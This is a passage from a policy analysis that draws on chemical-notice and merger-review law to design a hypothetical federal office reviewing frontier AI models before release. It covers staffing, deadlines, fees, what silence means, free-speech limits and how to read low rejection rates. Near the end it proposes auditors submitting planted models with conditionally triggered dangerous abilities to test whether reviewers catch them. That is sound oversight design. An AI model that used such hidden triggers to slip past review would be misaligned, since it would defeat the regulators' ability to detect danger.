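Even so, if 97.9% of deals wait 30 days and 2.1% wait 9.1 months, the average wait is only about 35 days. This estimate ignores refiling, which lengthens the wait, and early termination, which shortens it. The few long investigations add only about five days to the average, whereas the EPA must reach a finding on every PMN.

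### An AI office with thirty reviewers

In a hypothetical example, Congress creates a Frontier Review Office with 30 technical staff who each work 44 weeks a year, for a total of 1,320 person-weeks. A full review of one model takes five people six weeks, or 30 person-weeks, so the office can complete 44 reviews a year. Developers file 40 notices a year, so on paper the office has capacity for four more.

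If rework, such as handling late results or a newer version of the model, raises the time per review from 30 person-weeks to 40, the office can complete only 33 reviews a year and its queue grows by seven a year. After three years, 21 notices are waiting. Clearing them at 33 a year would take 0.64 years, so a new filing would wait more than seven months for its review to be finished, regardless of the statutory deadline.

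Either seven more reviewers at the start or a two-stage review like the one for mergers would have prevented this. If every notice got a screening of four person-weeks, and a quarter went on to a full review of 40 person-weeks, the year's work would total 560 person-weeks. The office would be busy less than half the time.

The office would need that slack because filings don't arrive evenly. Suppose Tarn released four models in seven weeks, evenly spaced, and each needed a full six-week review. Three reviews would sometimes overlap, occupying half of the office's reviewers while every other developer waited.

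The burden of a waiting period also depends on how often a company releases models. Officials, companies and lawmakers in Washington have argued over waits of 14, 30 and 90 days. With a new model about every 16 days, Tarn would finish a 14-day wait before filing its next notice. A 30-day wait would leave it with two models under review at once for much of the time. Under a 90-day wait, it would have five newer models in review by the time it could release the first.

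A wait need not reduce the number of releases, though. If officials can review several models at once, a 90-day rule delays each model by 90 days, and after the first three months models come out as often as before. The pace falls only when the office runs out of reviewers. Developers could also file while they finish their own safety work, so that part of the wait would add no delay. But customers would always be using a model three months behind the newest one, including hospitals and security teams with good reasons to want the new one.

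Reviewers can do much of their testing quickly by running many copies of a model in parallel. Studies of whether a model helps volunteers with a dangerous task, or interviews with the developer's staff, take longer because they depend on people. Two weeks seems enough for a screening that checks the filing and repeats the most important tests. Models that raise concern could then get six more weeks. These lengths are guesses until an office has reviewed some models, so it would make sense for Congress to set a maximum and let the regulator shorten the periods by rule. Officials should be able to end the wait early, and developers should be free to install an urgent security fix without waiting.

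### Who may stop the clock?

Pausing the clock is fair when the developer causes the delay. If Tarn leaves out a required test, or its servers go down and officials can't reach the model, the lost days shouldn't count toward the review period. If Tarn replaces the model on day 12 with a version that has had more training, officials should be able to repeat any test whose result the change could affect. They shouldn't automatically get a new review period, because developers would then put off safety improvements to avoid a restart.

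When the EPA was short of reviewers, it could extend a review formally, with published reasons and court review, or suspend it informally, with neither. It almost always chose the informal suspension. An AI law with the same two options would probably produce the same result, and Congress would learn about the backlog from auditors years later. The law could require the office to record the length of every pause, the reason for it and which side requested it, and to publish monthly totals. It could also cap the pauses that officials request, so that a backlog would show up as missed deadlines.

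The clock should start when the filing is complete, but officials should have only a few days to reject it as incomplete. Otherwise an office under pressure could meet its deadlines by rejecting more filings. Clear requirements would help more here than in chemical review, because a first-tier form that names the required tests leaves less room to argue about what is missing.

### Paying for reviewers

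Both systems charge filers. A 2024 EPA rule set the PMN fee at $37,000, or $6,480 for a small business, with an inflation increase due on October 1, 2026. Merger fees can be much higher. Under the FTC's 2026 schedule, the buyer pays from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for deals of about $5.9 billion or more. Calder would pay $275,000 for its $900 million purchase.

PMN fees fall far short of the cost of the EPA's work. At $37,000 each, the 192 notices filed in fiscal 2024 would have raised $7.1 million. The agency requested $124.2 million for its TSCA program in fiscal 2023, though that also pays for reviews of existing chemicals, which have separate fees. Congress allows fees to cover up to a quarter of the cost of carrying out the law. GAO reported that the first fee rule, from 2018, brought in only about 13% of an estimate that the EPA itself called "artificially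 low."

Even this income is uncertain. The EPA's authority to charge fees was due to lapse on September 30, 2026, and Congress extended it only to December 11 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Lawmakers had held hearings on a longer renewal but put it off as the midterm elections approached. An agency can't easily recruit a toxicologist, who needs long training, when its funding may stop in ten weeks.

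An AI office would have far fewer filers than either system, but some of them are very rich. If the 30 reviewers cost $300,000 each with overheads, and computing and outside experts cost another $6 million, the office would need $15 million a year, or $375,000 for each of 40 notices. At that rate, Tarn would pay about 0.02% of its annual revenue for one filing and Sedge Labs nearly 1%, so the fee should rise with the size of the company, as merger fees rise with the size of the deal.

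Relying on fees alone would be risky. If developers filed only 20 notices one year, the office would lose $7.5 million and might have to dismiss specialists it would need again the next year. Congress could fund the permanent staff with a multi-year appropriation and use the fees for computing and extra reviewers when filings surge.

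## What happens if the regulator says nothing before the deadline?

Suppose the review period for Tarn 4 ends and nobody at the Frontier Review Office has opened the file. Tarn may release the model the next morning under a notification regime, but under an approval regime it must keep waiting, perhaps for months, even though the office has found nothing wrong.

The default outcome is what the law provides in this situation. For new chemicals, Congress reversed it in 2016.

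### When silence let chemicals through

Before 2016, Marlow Resins could have started making its hardening agent 90 days after filing unless the EPA stopped it. The U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011) records the old procedure, which was slow for such a short deadline. Officials first had to find that they lacked the information to evaluate the chemical. They also had to find either that it might present an unreasonable risk or that large amounts would reach people or the environment. They could then propose an order restricting it, but no later than 45 days before the review period ended, which was day 45 of an ordinary review.

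Marlow could keep the proposed order from taking effect just by filing specific objections within 30 days. The EPA then had to ask a federal court for an injunction, unless the objections persuaded it that its findings were wrong. If Marlow objected on day 75, the EPA had 15 days left to go to court, though a judge could impose a temporary ban while hearing the case.

The judge had to grant the injunction if the EPA showed that it had too little information about the hardening agent and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. The EPA didn't have to prove in court that the chemical was harmful. An antitrust agency has to make a harder case to stop a merger.

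The EPA made a risk determination on about 20% of chemical submissions and "dropped" the other 80% from review, which let those chemicals go to market. Dropping a chemical didn't mean the agency had found it safe. The agency also didn't have to publish its reasons for letting an ordinary new chemical through, so outsiders couldn't tell whether reviewers had studied it and thought it harmless or had barely looked at it.

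### What Congress changed in 2016

The most important change in the 2016 amendments was to bar companies from starting production until the EPA had reviewed the notice and made a finding. Two changes to single words were also important. Replacing "may" with "shall" required the EPA to issue orders that it previously had discretion to propose. Replacing "and" with "or" between the two findings made a lack of information enough by itself. Congress also removed the filer's power to block an order by objecting.

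If the EPA misses its deadline now, it must refund the company's fee and still make the finding. The notice remains pending while the company waits. The agency can keep the fee if it certifies that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the review.

The refund is a weak penalty. Marlow would get back $37,000, which would cover less than two months of delay if the hardening agent were going to earn $20,000 a month. The refund is also rarely due, because companies agree to suspend the clock, which keeps almost every late review officially on time.

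A company that objects to an order must now take the EPA to court, whereas previously the EPA had to take the company to court. Such challenges can succeed. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit vacated nine of the ten orders that had kept chemicals off the market in that fiscal year.

The EPA's estimate that the 2016 change increased its workload roughly fivefold is probably too high. Under the old practice, reviewers still had to spend some time on a notice before dropping it. Companies also file fewer notices now, with 450 in fiscal 2017 and 192 in fiscal 2024. The old practice would have required about 90 findings for 450 notices, and the 2024 total is roughly double that. But each finding takes longer than a decision to drop a notice, because it has to stand up in court.

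The new system is still not full approval regulation, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines as required testing combined with a regulator's veto, as in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) review of new drugs. The EPA has had something close to a veto since 2016, but a company can still file a PMN without having tested anything.

### Who pays for silence

Merger law has kept the original default. If the agencies take no action before the waiting period ends, the companies may complete the merger, although an agency can still sue later.

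| | TSCA before 2016 | TSCA since 2016 | HSR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the regulator is silent | The company may start production | The company must wait | The companies may close |
| Who must go to court | The EPA, if the company objects to an order | The company, to overturn an order | The agency, to stop the deal |
| What that side must show | Too little information, plus possible risk or large exposure | That the EPA acted unlawfully | That the deal may substantially lessen competition |
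| Who bears the cost of delay | The company, for up to 180 days | The company and its customers, with no firm limit | The companies, usually for 30 days |
| Who bears the cost of a wrong yes | Workers and the public | Workers and the public | Consumers |
| Who suffers if the agency is short of staff | People exposed to chemicals nobody examined | Companies in the queue | Consumers, when a harmful deal goes unexamined |

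The difference in the last row affects politics as well as safety. When silence means yes, the harm from underfunding an agency is easy to miss, because people rarely know that a chemical they work with got little attention. Companies notice immediately when silence means no, which gives them a reason to lobby for more reviewers, but also for a weaker law. *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken TSCA.

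The better default depends on how fast the agency works, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one unreviewed AI model in 200 would cause $10 billion of harm that a review would have prevented. Letting an unreviewed model through then has an expected cost of $50 million. If delay costs $10 million a month, waiting three more months for the agency to finish costs $30 million and is the better choice, but waiting a year costs $120 million and is worse. If only one model in 1,000 is that dangerous, the expected harm is $10 million, so even the three-month wait isn't worth it.

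An approval rule therefore makes most sense when the regulator is well staffed, and it can be worse than no rule if the regulator is slow. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows the equivalent of the one-in-200 figure.

### Should AI developers have to wait for a yes?

Two papers from 2024 set out the arguments behind the opposing proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026. *Certified Safe* argues for approval, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements, and the manufacturer must prove that the plane meets each one. For example, once a two-engine plane reaches 400 feet after takeoff, it must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%.

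Tarn would go through similar steps. While it trained Tarn 4, officials would write the requirements and Tarn would plan the tests. Tarn would then run the tests and argue that the results met every requirement, and officials would repeat a sample of them. If officials were satisfied, they would issue a document listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. Tarn couldn't release the model until officials issued the document.

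One argument for requiring approval is that companies test more before they file, because a regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would collect for itself. Carpenter and Ezell, who are more skeptical of approval for AI, accept this point. They add that a company with a stream of new products has a reason to behave well, because it will need the regulator's trust next time.

The history of US drug regulation also gives some support for requiring approval. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing an ingredient used as antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded by requiring drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but a drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects abroad, came up for review under this rule in the early 1960s. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the US market by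 repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. If she had done nothing, the drug could have gone on sale. In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

The aviation record is less clear than *Certified Safe* suggests. The paper cites only two deaths in US commercial aviation from 2010 to its publication in 2024. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people.

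The main objection is that regulators don't yet know what to test AI for. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they can use large trials to measure how often this happens. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities like these to AI catastrophes. Testers also tend to look for failures somebody has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on housing lenders, but no scenario included a severe enough fall in house prices.

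A drug is also easier to define than a model. The molecule stays the same after approval, whereas customers can change what a model can do by fine-tuning it or building software around it. A regulator may never hear about a model that a small laboratory or a foreign government develops in secret. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

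*Certified Safe* concedes much of this, counting writing the requirements and proving that a model meets them among the hardest problems for its scheme. Nobody can yet write a requirement about biological risk or deception as precise as the 1.2% climb. Its answer on enforcement is better, since only a few companies can afford the computing that frontier training needs. Its answer on delay is weaker. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but even 11 months would be very long for an AI developer. The proposal also assumes that the few firms it covers would start no more than a few projects a year, which Tarn's four releases in seven weeks would exceed.

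Opponents of approval could instead rely on lawsuits to make developers pay for any harm they cause. *Certified Safe* counters that negligence is hard to prove when nobody understands the technology well, and that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer, leaving victims uncompensated. Because a developer can lose no more than it owns, it also has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

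Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they suggest that regulators could first learn from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, as drug regulators did over most of a century. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning.

The lack of good tests is a problem for notification too, because officials who can't recognize a dangerous model won't object to it. But an approval office without good tests would have to block everything or approve models on weak evidence, and its approval might reassure customers more than it should. Starting with notification seems better for models on a developer's own servers, because officials can still act after release and can learn from each filing. The case for starting with notification is much weaker when developers publish the weights.

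### When filing turns into licensing

Some critics fear that a duty to notify would turn into a requirement to get approval, and they point to China. In 2022 China began requiring certain internet platforms to file details of their recommendation algorithms within ten working days of launching a service. In 2023 it extended the filing system to generative AI offered to the public and required a security assessment. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, writes that regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values."

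Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and was arguing against a plan for federal review of new models. But the mechanism he describes is plausible. If a company can't launch a model without a registration number and officials can withhold it, their silence blocks the launch, whatever the filing is called.

He goes further and argues that a regulatory choke point in the United States will "inevitably become a tool of political power." The American record doesn't support "inevitably." After almost 50 years, mergers can still close if the regulator says nothing by the deadline. Chemical notices moved toward requiring approval because Congress voted for the change, not because officials gradually took more power.

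His narrower worry, that officials will extract political concessions from companies that need to get past them, has more support. In June 2025 the FTC settled its review of Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of a rival advertising group on the condition that the merged company not coordinate to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The FTC and Department of Justice present this as a measure against collusion. Still, companies that wanted to close the deal accepted a condition touching on politics, even though the law lets a merger proceed if regulators don't act before the deadline. Officials would have more leverage if the law required their approval.

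### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop speech before it happens. If releasing a model counts as speech, a mandatory waiting period could be a prior restraint.

The older cases on computer code don't settle the question. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that requiring a license to export encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

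Model weights seem harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and many models exist mainly to produce text. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

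If a court did treat a release as speech, the most useful precedent would be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board before showing them, and Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law left it to the exhibitor to challenge the board and didn't assure a prompt court decision. Under *Freedman*, the censor must either allow the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor must prove that the film isn't protected speech, and the court must decide quickly.

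The HSR Act's first 30 days would meet that standard fairly well, because the waiting period is fixed and the government has to sue to block a merger. The open-ended wait after a Second Request would be harder to defend. The old TSCA would do better than the current one, because a company's objection forced the EPA to go to court. A law that made Tarn wait indefinitely for approval would probably fail the standard.

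But courts don't always apply *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without those safeguards, because the rule had nothing to do with what people planned to say. An AI law could benefit from the same reasoning if it let officials object only to a model's abilities, such as breaking into computers. Loesel imagines officials first asking a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and later asking why the model disagrees with federal policy. The first demand has a good chance of surviving in court, but the second looks much more like the film censorship by Maryland's board in *Freedman*.

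### Between yes and no

A law could treat silence as approval but give officials more time in hard cases. After a two-week screening and a six-week full review, the Frontier Review Office might be allowed to extend the review once, by four weeks, if it publishes a reason. After 12 weeks at most, it would have to object or allow the release. The office should also have to mark a model as "not reviewed" if the deadline passes without a decision, so that Tarn couldn't advertise a model nobody had reviewed as cleared by the government.

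An emergency order could cover a danger that officials discover on the last day. The head of the office might be able to block a release for 14 days by naming a specific danger in writing, after which only a judge could extend the ban. For a short extension, the judge could reasonably apply the old TSCA's test of whether officials lack important information and the product may be dangerous. A longer ban should require stronger evidence, because otherwise a developer could lose months over a question that the office never answered.

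Regulators can often allow release with conditions instead of approving or blocking it outright. The EPA can let a company start production under restrictions while it develops missing data, as in Marlow's case. If officials are worried about Tarn 4's biological tests, they could let Tarn release the model without web search until they have repeated the tests. Tarn can enforce that condition because it runs the model on its own servers.

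Sedge Labs can't do the same, because anyone who downloads its weights can connect them to a search engine. The safety case for requiring explicit approval is strongest for published weights, since a mistake is permanent, but the free-speech case against it may also be strongest there, because putting a file online for everyone to study resembles publishing. As a compromise, the law could require the office to go to court before Sedge's deadline if it objects, and let the judge keep the weights offline during a fast hearing. But if nobody has looked at Sedge's filing by then, the weights will go out, so the office should review weight releases before anything else in its queue.

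## Does a low rejection rate mean that review is a formality?

Officials rarely block anything under either law. From June 2016 to August 1, 2025, the EPA completed 2,321 notices and kept 23 of the products, or 1%, off the market. The antitrust agencies were notified of 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025, and their lawsuits from that year had stopped one merger by the time they published their annual report. A frontier AI law would probably produce similar figures. A low rejection rate couldn't prove that the office rubber-stamped whatever developers sent it, though critics would cite it as proof and might be right about the office.

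### What counts as a rejection?

The latest full count from the EPA divides the 2,321 notices into four groups:

- The EPA allowed 787 (34%) without restrictions.
- It allowed 1,036 (45%) with restrictions.
- It did not allow 23 (1%).
- Companies withdrew 475 (20%).

The 23 include chemicals that a company may still be able to sell once it has done more tests, and a court later voided nine of the ten refusals from fiscal 2024. The EPA counts exemption applications separately and denied 369 of 2,610 (14%), though a company refused an exemption can still file a full notice.

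For mergers, the FTC and Department of Justice could have issued Second Requests in 1,944 of the 2,006 deals. They opened initial investigations into 189 and issued 41 Second Requests. They also took 18 enforcement actions, two of them against deals that nobody had reported under the HSR Act. The 18 were five lawsuits, five settlements, four deals that the companies abandoned and four that they restructured. Of the five lawsuits, the agencies stopped the heart valve merger with one, settled two, lost one and were awaiting trial in the other.

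| What counts as a rejection | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **New chemicals (2,321 notices)** | | |
| The EPA does not allow the product | 23 | 1.0% |
| The EPA does not allow it, or the company withdraws | 498 | 21.5% |
| Anything except unrestricted permission | 1,534 | 66.1% |
| **Mergers (1,944 deals)** | | |
| A court stops the deal | 1 | 0.05% |
| A court stops it, or the companies abandon it under scrutiny | Up to 5 | 0.3% |
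| Any enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |
| A Second Request | 41 | 2.1% |
| An initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |

The merger percentages are approximate because an action in one year often concerns a deal from the year before. They also depend on the denominator, since sixteen actions equal 0.8% of all deals but 39% of the number of Second Requests.

The rates also change without any change in the law. Of the products it finished reviewing, the EPA allowed 66% without restrictions in fiscal 2019, but only 14% in fiscal 2023. It denied none of the 309 exemption applications it finished reviewing in 2019, but 39% of those in 2022. A change of president doesn't fully explain this, because the EPA has remained strict under the second Trump administration. Prero, Culleen and colleagues calculate in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* that 84% of the EPA's determinations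 in fiscal 2025 imposed some regulation. In roughly the first half of 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond, the EPA made only 13 "not likely" findings, and every other completed review led to an order.

Merger enforcement also shifted. *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart) counts 32 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 and 18 in fiscal 2025, although the number of filings barely changed. Settlements rose from about 6% of the actions to almost 40%.

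### Four explanations for a low rate

A low rejection rate could have any of these causes, and each would leave different evidence:

- **Most filings are harmless.** Products that officials cleared without conditions would cause little harm later, even when outsiders looked for it.
- **Companies don't file the dangerous ones.** When review became stricter, dangerous products would disappear from the filings faster than harmless ones.
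- **Officials and companies fix the problems.** Products would change between filing and clearance, and the changes would work.
- **Reviewers miss the danger or ignore it.** Cleared products would cause harm that officials could have predicted, and records might show managers overruling staff who had raised concerns.

More than one can be true of the same system.

### Fewer filings

Deterrence is hard to measure because companies don't file notices for products they have abandoned, but a drop in filings can be a clue. Companies submitted an average of 617 PMNs a year from fiscal 2010 through 2015, according to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. In fiscal 2024 they submitted 167, 73% fewer.

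The drop in PMNs after the 2016 amendments may have had causes other than the deterrence of hazardous chemicals. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) attributes the drop to uncertainty about how long reviews would take, and dates it to 2016 through 2018. But the EPA's counts show another sharp drop, from 371 PMNs in fiscal 2018 to 178 in fiscal 2019. The EPA began collecting fees under the amended law in 2019 and was unusually lenient that year, so the fees seem a likelier cause of this second drop than fear of rejection. A fee discourages companies from submitting chemicals with small markets, whether or not the chemicals are dangerous.

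The number of filings alone doesn't show whether companies dropped toxic solvents or harmless dyes. A test for deterrence would have to compare the hazards of the chemicals in notices from before and after 2016. If the share with worrying analogues had fallen, deterrence would look more plausible.

### Conditions and withdrawals

The evidence for negotiation is much clearer. Before the 2016 amendments, the EPA had received 40,151 PMNs and issued 1,729 consent orders, which are restrictions that the company agrees to and signs. Consent orders therefore amounted to about 4% of notices, whereas 45% of notices have ended in restrictions since the amendments. Outright refusals are still rare, so the rejection rate does not reflect most of what the amendments changed.

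Withdrawals, such as the 1,600 that GAO counted by 2005, are harder to interpret. The older statistics listed 2,082 PMNs as "withdrawn in face of action," more than the number of consent orders, but the current table puts all withdrawals together. Many chemicals also never reach production. By June 2016 companies had sent the EPA only 14,206 notices of commencement, about one for every three PMNs.

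A negotiated condition is also useful only if it reduces the risk. If Marlow's customers ignore the order to wear respirators, its hardening agent will harm painters even though the EPA identified the risk and acted on it.

A current lawsuit challenges the EPA's conditional approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club sued in August. The EPA had allowed both chemicals under consent orders that let production continue past set limits only if the companies submit certain test results. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization that announced the suit, says the EPA had identified possible risks "including cancer, neurological harm, and even sudden death" and admitted that it lacked the information to calculate them.

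The EPA would count both chemicals as allowed with restrictions. The agency can see that outcome as controlling a risk while it waited for data, but the groups suing see it as letting a dangerous product onto the market before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Deciding between these views requires knowing the terms of the orders, the exposure they permit and, eventually, the test results.

The public record of merger negotiations has gaps too. Akin Gump found that neither agency issued a press release when closing at least 55% of the publicly known Second Request investigations that ended in 2025. Most of those deals closed. The law firm has also identified "shadow settlements," in which companies restructured a deal or sold part of a business without a formal agreement. Such a deal can look as if officials investigated it and found nothing wrong.

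### What happened after mergers closed

Economists can check merger decisions by comparing prices before and after a deal. This evidence is fairly reassuring for consumer goods but much less so for hospitals.

The first version of a study of consumer goods used store scanner data to examine 50 mergers, each worth at least $280 million, between makers of products sold in grocery stores and other large shops. The mergers affected 126 product markets, according to NBER's *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices*. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023), which contains the latest results, estimates that the average merger changed prices by −0.6% to 1.0%, depending on the method.

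That average supports the view that most deals are harmless, but the effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. If the effects followed a bell curve, with the mean and standard deviation at the midpoints of their ranges, prices would have risen by more than 5% after about a fifth of the mergers.

The researchers also built a model of how the agencies choose which deals to challenge. Officials behaved as if they challenged mergers they expected to raise prices by more than 4.8% to 6.3%. According to the model, a stricter policy would prevent more of the mergers that raise prices and block very few that lower them, but it would give the agencies much more work. This suggests officials could reject more deals without making many mistakes, if they had the staff.

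*Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?* (Brot, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 1,000 hospital mergers from 2002 to 2020. The FTC took action against 13. The paper finds that the FTC could have used its standard screening tools to predict that 20% of the mergers would meaningfully reduce competition. Among mergers from 2010 to 2015, those that the tools flagged led to price increases of more than 5%.

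Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reports that 238 mergers were flagged. Even if all 13 FTC actions were against these mergers, officials challenged only about 5% of them. Some of the other 225 may have done no harm, since the price increase is an average. But this is good evidence that the FTC's rate of action was low partly because it let harmful deals through.

Some of these misses were partly due to the filing threshold, not just the review. Brot and colleagues estimate that the HSR Act required companies to report only about half of the flagged mergers, so officials should have heard about roughly 119 in advance. If all 13 actions concerned those deals, the FTC challenged 11% of them.

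The researchers suspect that the FTC lacked money. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, they estimated that the short-run harm from hospital mergers roughly equaled the FTC's entire budget, which averaged $315 million a year from 2010 to 2015.

### Pressure on the EPA's assessors

Outsiders know less about the EPA's mistakes, because prices don't show whether a chemical is poisoning people, but they have some evidence of how the agency treated staff who raised concerns. In September 2024 the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, concluded that officials had retaliated against three of five scientists for expressing differing scientific opinions about chemical assessments.

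The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) on one of the five describes pressure to clear the backlog, which managers called "intense." It fell hardest on the human health assessors because their part of the review took longest. They had to choose a tested analogue for each new chemical, and then choose the dose in the analogue's studies at which concern should begin. The division had no written guidance on choosing the analogue, which left room for honest disagreement.

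Senior officials considered some assessors too "conservative," meaning too ready to identify hazards. In April 2020 the deputy director of the toxics office complained that assessors were "trying to indict every chemical." The next month, the office's senior science adviser and another official changed the doses in one assessment, and a concern about reproductive toxicity disappeared from the chemical's safety data sheet, the document that tells workers about hazards. The scientist who wrote the assessment objected.

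The review process gave assessors an incentive to find fewer hazards, even without an order to overlook any. The average case went through two or three rounds of rework after the company saw the EPA's tentative conclusion. One witness told investigators that cases moved faster when assessors identified fewer hazards. An assessor who raised a concern therefore made more work for everyone and risked being labeled slow.

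The inspector general found that the scientist's lower performance rating was retaliation, but did not reach that conclusion about a later transfer. The official responsible for the rating disagreed, saying that the rating reflected overall performance, including meeting deadlines. *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), an earlier audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found no explicit 90-day requirement in the staff's performance standards. Both findings can be true, since a manager can penalize slow work without a written rule.

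The audit also concluded that the division couldn't be sure its reviews worked as intended. Until September 2021, its record systems didn't track edits to documents written during a review, so it is hard to tell who removed a warning and why. The inspector general attributed these problems to a shortage of staff.

In a more serious accusation, Kyla Bennett, science policy director at PEER, the nonprofit that filed complaints for the scientists, says managers repeatedly deleted findings that a chemical caused cancer. The inspector general's retaliation reports don't settle that, because investigators examined how the EPA had treated its scientists, not whether the chemicals were safe. The disputes in the detailed report took place in 2019 and 2020, when the EPA allowed 66% and then 55% of products without restrictions. Pressure on assessors may have contributed to those high figures, but nobody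 has shown how much.

One PFAS case shows that a cleared chemical can cause trouble even when reviewers notice the risk, if they restrict only one source of the chemical. In 2009 the EPA let DuPont produce GenX chemicals, which are used to make nonstick coatings, under a consent order that required it to capture nearly all releases to air and water. In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in the river that supplied their drinking water. Chemours, the DuPont spin-off that ran the plant upstream, said the discharges came from a different process that made GenX as a byproduct, which the order didn't cover.

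### Two offices that block 2%

Suppose the Frontier Review Office receives 200 filings in its first five years, and four of the models are dangerous. The table compares a good version of the office with a poor one.

| | Good office | Poor office |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Harmless models blocked | 1 of 196 (0.5%) | 3 of 196 (1.5%) |
| All models blocked | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
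| Dangerous models released | 1 | 3 |

Both offices have a rejection rate of 2%. The general formula is:

rejection rate = (share dangerous × detection rate) + (share harmless × false-alarm rate)

The good office's rejection rate is (0.02 × 0.75) + (0.98 × 0.005), or about 2%. The poor office's is (0.02 × 0.25) + (0.98 × 0.015), also about 2%. Outsiders usually know only the rejection rate, and many combinations of the other figures would produce it.

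An office can even lower its rejection rate without letting more dangerous models through. If the good office persuaded developers to fix the three dangerous models it caught, it would block only the one harmless model, and its rejection rate would fall to 0.5%. The public would be just as safe, and three more models would reach customers. A legislator who judged the office by its rejection rate would think it had become weaker.

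Auditors could review some cleared models again to tell the offices apart, but dangerous models are rare, so a small sample would probably miss them. If auditors picked 20 of the 196 released models at random, they would have a 10% chance of including the good office's one mistake and a 28% chance of including at least one of the poor office's three. They would therefore learn little about either office if they found no mistakes.

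Planted cases would work better. Auditors could give a model a dangerous ability that appears only under certain conditions and submit it under a cooperating developer's name. With 20 such models, the good office should catch about 15 and the poor one about five, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The EPA could similarly give assessors a well-studied toxic chemical with its test data removed. Planted cases can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and reviewers might learn to recognize the cases. Reviewing them would also take time, so the office might run four a year instead of 20 at once.

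### What an AI regulator should publish

The EPA already has a useful model. Its public table lets anyone look up a notice by year and see its status, its final determination and the date of any significant new use rule, although a consent order doesn't appear as the outcome until both sides have signed it. The EPA adds a case only after an internal meeting early in the review. An AI office could publish a similar table, leaving out details that would help an attacker, along with the following:

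- **Every outcome.** The office should separate models released unchanged, changed during review, released with conditions, withdrawn, blocked, and released because time ran out.
- **What changed.** If Tarn added a safeguard after officials broke the old one, the entry should include that, even if nobody signed a formal agreement.
- **Why developers withdrew.** The office should record whether it had raised a concern, and whether the developer later filed a similar model.
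- **Overruled reviewers.** The office should keep every version of an assessment and publish how often managers removed or weakened a staff finding.
- **Test scores.** An outside auditor should report how many planted cases the office caught and how many harmless models it wrongly flagged.
- **Later incidents.** When a cleared model contributes to serious harm, the office should publish whether its reviewers had considered that danger and whether any condition had failed.

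Individual entries would be more useful than percentages because the office would handle so few cases. With 40 filings a year, a 2% rejection rate would mean blocking four models in five years. One more or one fewer would change the rate by a quarter, but a reader could study all four decisions in an afternoon.

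## How can filings stay confidential without hiding danger?

If a regulator published every filing, companies would write them for rivals and journalists, and officials would learn less. But people exposed to a danger might never hear of it if nothing were published. Merger filings are almost entirely secret. Chemical notices are supposed to be public except for trade secrets, but for decades companies withheld much more than that.

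### Why merger filings are secret

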